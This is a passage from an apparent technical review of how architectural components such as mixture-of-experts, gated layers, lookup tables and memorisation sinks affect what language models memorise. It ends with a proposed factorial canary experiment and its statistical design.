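If looping leaves capacity unchanged, the first two models should store about the same number of facts and the third about four times as many. On questions that combine several facts, the second should come closer to the third, as long as all three have stored those facts.

### Lookup memories

A lookup memory takes the separation further by adding a large table of trainable entries and using only a few of them for each token. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) presents DeepSeek's Engram, a design of this type. Like a mixture of experts, it adds weights without a similar increase in computation.

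Engram-27B is derived from a mixture-of-experts model of the same size, MoE-27B, and all the study's models were trained on the same 262 billion tokens with the same optimiser. A difference between these two models would be good evidence about whether it is better to put inactive weights in experts or in a table. A third model, Engram-40B, keeps the same main network and amount of computation but enlarges the table to 18.5 billion weights, which tests the effect of the table's size.

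The evaluation covers text prediction, factual knowledge, reasoning, reading comprehension, code and mathematics. A higher score on factual questions would not show whether the model copies more of its training text. To test this, researchers could insert random facts and canaries into the training text, repeat them different numbers of times, and compare the two 27-billion-weight models. They could also switch off the table after training. If the model lost the inserted facts but could still solve new arithmetic problems, the table would be storing examples while the main network computed rules. As a control, they could switch off a random set of experts with the same number of weights, since removing any large part of a network can damage it.

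### Capacity, speed and preference

A component can affect memorisation by changing how much a network can store, how quickly it stores it, or whether it copies examples when a rule would fit equally well. A single score at the end of training can't separate these effects. The experiments on language models support the following conclusions, where a dash marks an effect they don't establish:

| Component | Capacity per weight | Speed of memorising | Copying or rule-learning |
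|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1.3 times lower | Slower, by an uncertain amount | Possibly more copying |
| Gated layers | Little or no change | Slower | – |
| Canon layers | – | Faster in models with gated layers or experts | – |
| Fixed-size state | – | Probably faster than a transformer | – |
| Gain and bias of layer normalisation | – | – | More copying of false labels in post-normalised models |
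| Looping | No increase reported | – | Better use of stored facts |

To separate capacity from speed, a researcher needs to train models on random data and measure storage after several different numbers of exposures. Suppose the storage per weight after e exposures is C(1 − 2^(−e/h)), where C is the capacity and h is the number of exposures needed to store half of it. An ordinary GPT-2 with C = 2 and h = 100 would store 1 bit per weight after 100 exposures and almost 2 after 1,000. A gated network with the same capacity but h = 143 would store 1.3 times less than GPT-2 after 100 exposures, but less than 1% less after 1,000. A difference in speed alone can therefore produce the pattern that Allen-Zhu and Li observed. For their expert models, C would be about 1.5 and h about 122, so most of the reduction in storage would come from lower capacity.

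*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) used random binary sequences to measure both effects across several architectures. Capacity depended mainly on the number of weights, and larger models memorised faster. Memorisation also sped up during training, which the simple curve does not allow for, so researchers should measure more than two points. Random sequences have no rule to learn, so this design can't measure a preference between copying and rule-learning.

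To test whether a design favours learning a rule over memorising examples, researchers need data that a network can fit either way, such as part of an addition table. They train two designs until both fit the examples equally well, then test them on the missing sums. If one design gets more of these sums right, but both memorise random data at the same speed and up to the same limit, the difference is in their inductive bias.

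Examples with false labels give less direct evidence, because a network that follows the rule on them fits the training data less well. It may also have learned the rule first and not yet had time to memorise the exceptions. Singhal and Kim found that the post-normalised model ELECTRA, without the gains and biases, memorised fewer false labels and predicted more true ones as training went on. A network that was only slow to memorise should have memorised more false labels over time, so this trend is better evidence of a preference for the rule than the final score.

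## Testing the account on new designs and larger models

A researcher who has measured memorisation in five designs can always find an explanation that fits all five results, so a causal account also has to be tested on new predictions that could turn out to be wrong. For example, if gated layers reduce memorisation because they slow down training, then a gated network that trains faster for some other reason should memorise more, including at sizes nobody has tried.

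One test is to build a network that should memorise training examples mainly in a chosen part if the account is correct. Another is to check whether an effect found in small networks also appears in larger ones.

### Where ordinary networks store memorised examples

Earlier studies had concluded that image classifiers memorise hard examples in their last few layers. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested this conclusion on two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. They gave wrong labels to 10% of the training images and counted an image as memorised if the network reproduced its wrong label.

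In one experiment, researchers rewound one layer of a trained network by replacing its weights with those from earlier in training. Rewinding the final layers had little effect on the memorised images, even when the earlier weights dated from when the network reproduced fewer than 20% of the wrong labels. The layers that mattered most differed between architectures but were largely the same for correctly and wrongly labelled images.

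In a stricter test, they reset one layer to its initial weights and retrained only that layer, using only correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network still gave nearly all the wrong labels afterwards, so the other layers must have held enough information to produce them. If the network gives few of the wrong labels after retraining, that doesn't prove that memorisation depended on the reset layer. While one layer of an MNIST network was being retrained, the network reproduced over 70% of the wrong labels at one point, but under 10% by the end.

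Maini and colleagues then searched for individual neurons, which they define as whole channels in a convolutional layer. For each image, they switched off the most important neurons until the prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 neurons for wrongly labelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. The neurons were spread over many layers.

They conclude that a few scattered neurons hold each memorised example. However, a wrongly labelled image resembles many images of its true class, so almost any damage to the network may change its prediction for that image. Comparing these images with correctly labelled ones on which the network is equally confident would help to show whether a prediction changes because it is fragile or because the damaged neurons hold the example.

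### Giving each example its own neurons

The next step was to control the location. In a method called example-tied dropout, some channels in each layer are always active, and each training image also has a small set of extra channels that are active only when the network trains on that image. After training, the researchers switch off all the extra channels. The results before and after this were:

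| Data set | Wrong labels reproduced | Accuracy on correct training labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

Most of the correctly labelled images that the network lost were ambiguous or unusual, as one would expect from Feldman's long-tail account.

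Limited capacity in the permanent channels probably doesn't explain the result. When 60% of the channels are always active, they have about 36% of the weights between one layer and the next, yet they reproduced at most 6.9% of the wrong labels. An ordinary sparse network with 40% of its weights fitted 99.8% of those labels.

### Memorisation sinks

Wrong labels contradict the pattern in the data, but most of the text that language models memorise is ordinary. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found in *Memorization Sinks* that this difference matters. They trained a transformer with about 344 million weights on 20,000 short stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. In a second version, the repeated material included random token strings attached to 100 stories.

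Two existing methods were used to find the neurons responsible for the repeated material and switch them off. Switching off the neurons for the repeated stories damaged the model's predictions on new stories more than switching off those for the random strings. One method removed the random strings very effectively but worked poorly on the stories.

Ghosal and colleagues argue that this happens because gradient descent tends to find solutions with a small norm. Suppose memorising a story means raising one output by 1. Using a single feature takes a weight of 1, with a squared norm of 1. Using five equally active features takes five weights of 0.2, with a total squared norm of 0.2. Some of those features will also be useful for other text. Their proof covers a two-layer linear network and assumes that a solution that shares features in this way can fit all the training data.

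Ghosal and colleagues tried to isolate memorisation by letting repeated text change only one set of neurons, the memorisation neurons, and all other text change only the rest. The model learned more slowly, and removing the memorisation neurons made its predictions on new text worse. The memorisation neurons were still active on ordinary text, so the other neurons had adapted to them. For example, if the correct output is 1 and the memorisation neurons contribute 0.3, the other neurons learn to contribute 0.7, and removing the memorisation neurons leaves an output of 0.7.

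Their own method, MemSinks, keeps 70% of the neurons in each feed-forward layer active for all text. The other 30% are sinks. Each training sequence has an identifier that selects a fixed subset of the sinks, so every repetition of the sequence activates the same ones. Different sequences can share sinks. After training, the researchers remove all the sinks.

This should work because other text partly overwrites what a network has memorised. A simplified version of their calculation shows how. Suppose each repetition of a sequence adds 1 to its memorisation score in a group of neurons, and each training step on other text subtracts d if those neurons are active. After k repetitions and n other steps, the scores are

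shared neurons: k − nd

sinks: k − pnd

where p is the share of other text that activates the same sinks. With k = 100, n = 9,000 and d = 0.01, the shared neurons score 10. The sinks score 73 if p is 0.3, but only 37 if p is 0.7.

The experiments agree with two predictions of this mechanism. Memorised text was no longer isolated when p was raised to 0.7. The isolation also weakened when repetitions were given inconsistent identifiers half the time, although the method tolerated inconsistency up to 10% of the time. These results are stronger evidence for the mechanism than the method's success alone, because a different explanation might not predict them.

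In the model trained on stories, removing the sinks raised the loss on repeated stories from nearly zero to about 66% of its value in a model that hadn't memorised them. The loss on new stories was about the same as with ordinary training. Ghosal and colleagues also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on 1 and 2 billion tokens, mostly web text with a small share of repeated stories. Removing the sinks closed at least half the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The models predicted new stories at least as well as models trained on each story only once.

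### What engineered networks prove about ordinary ones

MemSinks shows that a designer can move much of a model's memorisation into chosen neurons without losing the general benefit of repeated text. It doesn't show that ordinary transformers separate the two, and failed attempts to remove repeated stories from them suggest that they don't.

The method also changes more than the architecture, because it gives the network an identifier for each sequence, which ordinary training does not supply, and a rule for switching neurons on and off. At least a third of the story model's memorisation, as measured by loss, remained after the researchers removed the sinks. They did not test whether carefully chosen prompts could still extract the stories.

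A mixture of experts also activates different neurons for different text, but its learned router has to balance the load across experts, so repetitions of one document won't necessarily reach rarely used experts. Ghosal and colleagues cite evidence that experts specialise mainly in low-level syntax. One could test the forgetting mechanism in this architecture by training two models that are identical except that one uses the usual router and the other chooses experts from a document's identifier. If the mechanism depends on protection from other text, the second model should store more of its memorised text in the assigned experts.

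### Whether an effect survives a change of size

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten architectures by training over 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion weights. All trained on the same web text for about 524,000 steps with the same optimiser. These are some of their scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests:

| Architecture | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
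|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 56.9 | 65.3 | 74.0 | 78.3 | 81.5 |
| Evolved transformer | 57.1 | 66.2 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| Transformer with gated layers | 57.0 | 67.4 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 82.9 |
| Transformer with mixed output distributions | 57.9 | 67.1 | 73.9 | 79.7 | 81.4 |

The standard transformer ranges from about 16 million weights at the smallest of five sizes to 2.9 billion at the largest. The evolved transformer, which came from an automated search over designs, is slightly better than the standard one at the two smallest sizes and worse at the other three, so a researcher who tested only small models would have chosen the wrong design for larger ones.

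The result for gated layers is less convincing. They do better than the standard design at four sizes but 4 points worse at the "large" size, even though the large gated model predicted its pretraining text better. With one score per model and no measure of variation between seeds, an unlucky fine-tuning run could explain the lower score.

Tay and colleagues found that the standard transformer generally gained the most from extra computation. However, they used the same recipe for all the designs and warn that they scaled the largest mixture of experts poorly. Model size also combined several factors, since going from "large" to "XL" widened the standard transformer's feed-forward layers and added attention heads without adding layers. The study measured performance, not memorisation, and is now mainly of historical interest.

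*Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova et al., 2026) studies how model size affects the balance between memorising facts and generalising from them. Its eight invented entities form a tree of pairs and groups of four. Entities in the same pair share six properties, those in the same group of four but different pairs share four, and all eight share two. The training text states these properties but never mentions the groups.

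One entity also has a new property that never appears with its partner in the text. If the model has learned the tree, it should predict that the partner has this property too. The researchers measured the model's advantage as the log-probability of that property for the partner minus the average log-probability of control properties, which belong to entities outside the pair. If the model gives the property a probability of 0.03 and each control 0.01, the advantage is ln 3, or about 1.1. The advantage disappeared when the training text lacked the shared properties.

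They continued training Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, adding these same facts and using the same number of steps for each model. Larger models memorised the facts faster but had a smaller advantage, both early in training and at the end of the period when facts were added. The advantage also shrank with size in OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights.

The researchers suggest that large models memorise each fact so quickly that learning the groups would do little to reduce the training loss. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because memorisation speed and group learning both changed with model size, and nobody varied memorisation speed separately. Each model also kept the learning rate from its original training, so size and learning rate may have varied together. Every batch contained the invented facts, so the models saw them far more often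 than they would normally see rare facts. The finding applies to a fixed amount of data, and larger models might learn the groups if trained on more.

### A complete factorial study

*Hubble* (2025) varies several factors together to study memorisation. Its eight main models cover every combination of two model sizes, two amounts of training text, and the presence or absence of inserted test material. Two further models have 8 and 32 layers but about the same number of weights. A study of architecture could vary several components in the same way.

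Suppose researchers want to test the explanation that gated layers memorise less after a few exposures because they train slowly, and that Canon layers recover part of the loss by speeding up training. They vary four components:

- ordinary or gated feed-forward layers
- no Canon layers or Canon layers
- post-normalisation or pre-normalisation
- 12 wide layers or 24 narrower ones with about the same number of weights

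This gives 16 designs. Training each at three sizes (20, 100 and 500 million weights) with five seeds takes 16 × 3 × 5 = 240 runs. Every run uses the same 10 billion tokens of ordinary text and the same training recipe.

The researchers also create 2,000 canaries, each an invented name followed by a random eight-digit code. The code contains log₂ 10⁸ = 26.6 bits. Each run trains on its own random selection of 1,000 canaries, which appear 16 times each at evenly spaced points. The memorisation score is

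M = (average log₂ p(code) for included canaries) − (average log₂ p(code) for excluded canaries)

If the average is −10.6 for the included canaries and −26.6 for the excluded ones, the model has memorised 16 bits per canary. The excluded canaries are necessary, even though nobody could guess their codes, because training on the included canaries teaches the model that eight digits follow a name, which raises the probability of every code. Subtracting the excluded canaries' average removes this increase. Because the selection is random, the two groups otherwise differ only by chance.

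Suppose the average scores over all sizes and the other two components are:

| | No Canon layers | Canon layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layers | 16 bits | 16 bits |
| Gated layers | 12 bits | 14 bits |

Gating lowers the score by 4 bits without Canon layers and by 2 bits with them, so its main effect is −3 bits and its interaction with Canon layers is 2 bits. The study can also estimate the other three main effects, the other five interactions between pairs of components, and how each effect changes with size. It could also estimate interactions among three or four components, but these are harder to interpret.

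If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 bits, the standard error is 2√(2/120) = 0.26 bits for a main effect and 2√(4/60) = 0.52 bits for the interaction. The sample size is the number of runs, because canaries in the same run share weights and so are not independent.

Changing one component at a time would be less efficient. With 240 runs, the researchers could train a baseline and four altered designs with 16 seeds at each size. The standard error of each effect would be 0.41 bits, and they would learn nothing about interactions.

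### The mediator and the recorded prediction

The proposed mediator is the amount a network learns from each exposure to a code. To measure it, the researchers record the code's log-probability just before and just after each training step that includes it. The fall in log-probability before the next exposure measures forgetting.

Suppose an ordinary network gains 2 bits from each exposure and forgets 1 bit before the next. After 16 exposures it has 16 bits. A gated network that gains 1.75 bits and forgets 1 ends with 12, and so does one that gains 2 bits and forgets 1.25. The two gated networks have the same final score, but only the first fits the proposed mechanism.

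The researchers should train the two smaller sizes first and record their predictions before training the largest. They could predict that gating will lower the score by about 4 bits at 500 million weights without Canon layers, because it reduces the gain per exposure. With 20 runs of each kind, the standard error of this effect would be 0.63 bits. They could agree beforehand to reject the prediction if the whole 95% confidence interval for the measured effect lies above −1 bit.

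If gated networks memorised less but gained just as much from each exposure, the effect would still be real, but the proposed mechanism would be wrong. If Canon layers helped ordinary and gated networks equally, the explanation of the interaction would be wrong. The largest size alone is a weak test of this last prediction, because the interaction would have a standard error of 0.89 bits there. More seeds at that size would help, but its 80 runs already take about 81% of the computation.

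Recording the predictions also guards against false positives. Four components give 15 main effects and interactions. If none were real, 15 independent tests at the 5% level would still have a 54% chance of producing at least one false positive.

Even if the prediction succeeds, gain per exposure might only accompany the real cause rather than mediate the effect. To test this, the researchers could do a few extra runs in which they raise the learning rate of the gated layers until those layers gain 2 bits per exposure. If the mechanism is correct, most of the difference in memorisation should disappear.

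### How the study could still mislead

Canaries may behave differently from real text. Ghosal and colleagues found a difference when they tried to remove both from a model. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that leakage also varies among canaries, depending on the kind of tokens in the secret and how often the text appears.

Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, found large effects of this kind when fine-tuning language models. They trained a 20-billion-weight model to produce four-digit codes, then tested it without the codes in the prompt. When the training prompt had also omitted the code, the median exposure score reached its maximum of 13.29 bits after 16 appearances. When the training prompt had included the code, the median stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 appearances, because the model had learned to copy the code from the prompt. As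 with the omitted codes, context doesn't help to predict the random codes in the factorial study, but it often helps to predict what comes next in a real passage.

Canaries can also affect one another. In the same model, codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 bits when every canary appeared four times, and 13.29 bits when the training data also contained canaries with other numbers of repetitions. Giving every run 1,000 canaries with 16 appearances each avoids this difference. But a design could still score well because it learns the common format quickly, which makes each new code easier to store. A few runs with only 100 canaries would show whether this affects the scores.

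The researchers could also add natural passages written for the study, include a random half of them in each run, and compare how the components affect memorisation of the passages and the codes. If gating reduced memorisation of codes but not of passages, the conclusion about gating would apply only to codes.

The shared recipe may also favour one design, for example if the researchers tuned it for a gated, pre-normalised network. They can test a high and a low learning rate without adding runs by giving the high rate to designs with an even number of the second options listed above and the low rate to the others. The main effects of the components are then confounded only with four-factor interactions, and the pairwise interactions only with three-factor ones. Testing both rates is worth this confounding if the three- and four-factor interactions are small.

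The timing of the canaries matters for a similar reason. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that canaries placed near the end of training had the highest exposure when the learning rate was constant and the lowest when it fell towards the end. Spacing canaries evenly through training reduces this effect, but a different learning-rate schedule could still change which design memorises most.

Finally, all three sizes may be too small to represent the models people care about. With 10 billion tokens for every size, the smallest model trains on 500 tokens per weight and the largest on only 20, so the apparent effect of size depends on the choice to fix the number of tokens. Extrapolating to larger models is also very uncertain. Suppose the main effect of gating is −4, −3 and −2 bits at the three sizes. A straight line through these values, with each fivefold increase in size as one step, reaches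 zero at 12.5 billion weights, but its 95% confidence interval there runs from about −2 to +2 bits, even if the trend is straight. Training just the ordinary and gated versions of one design at that size would give a more reliable estimate than any line through the smaller models.
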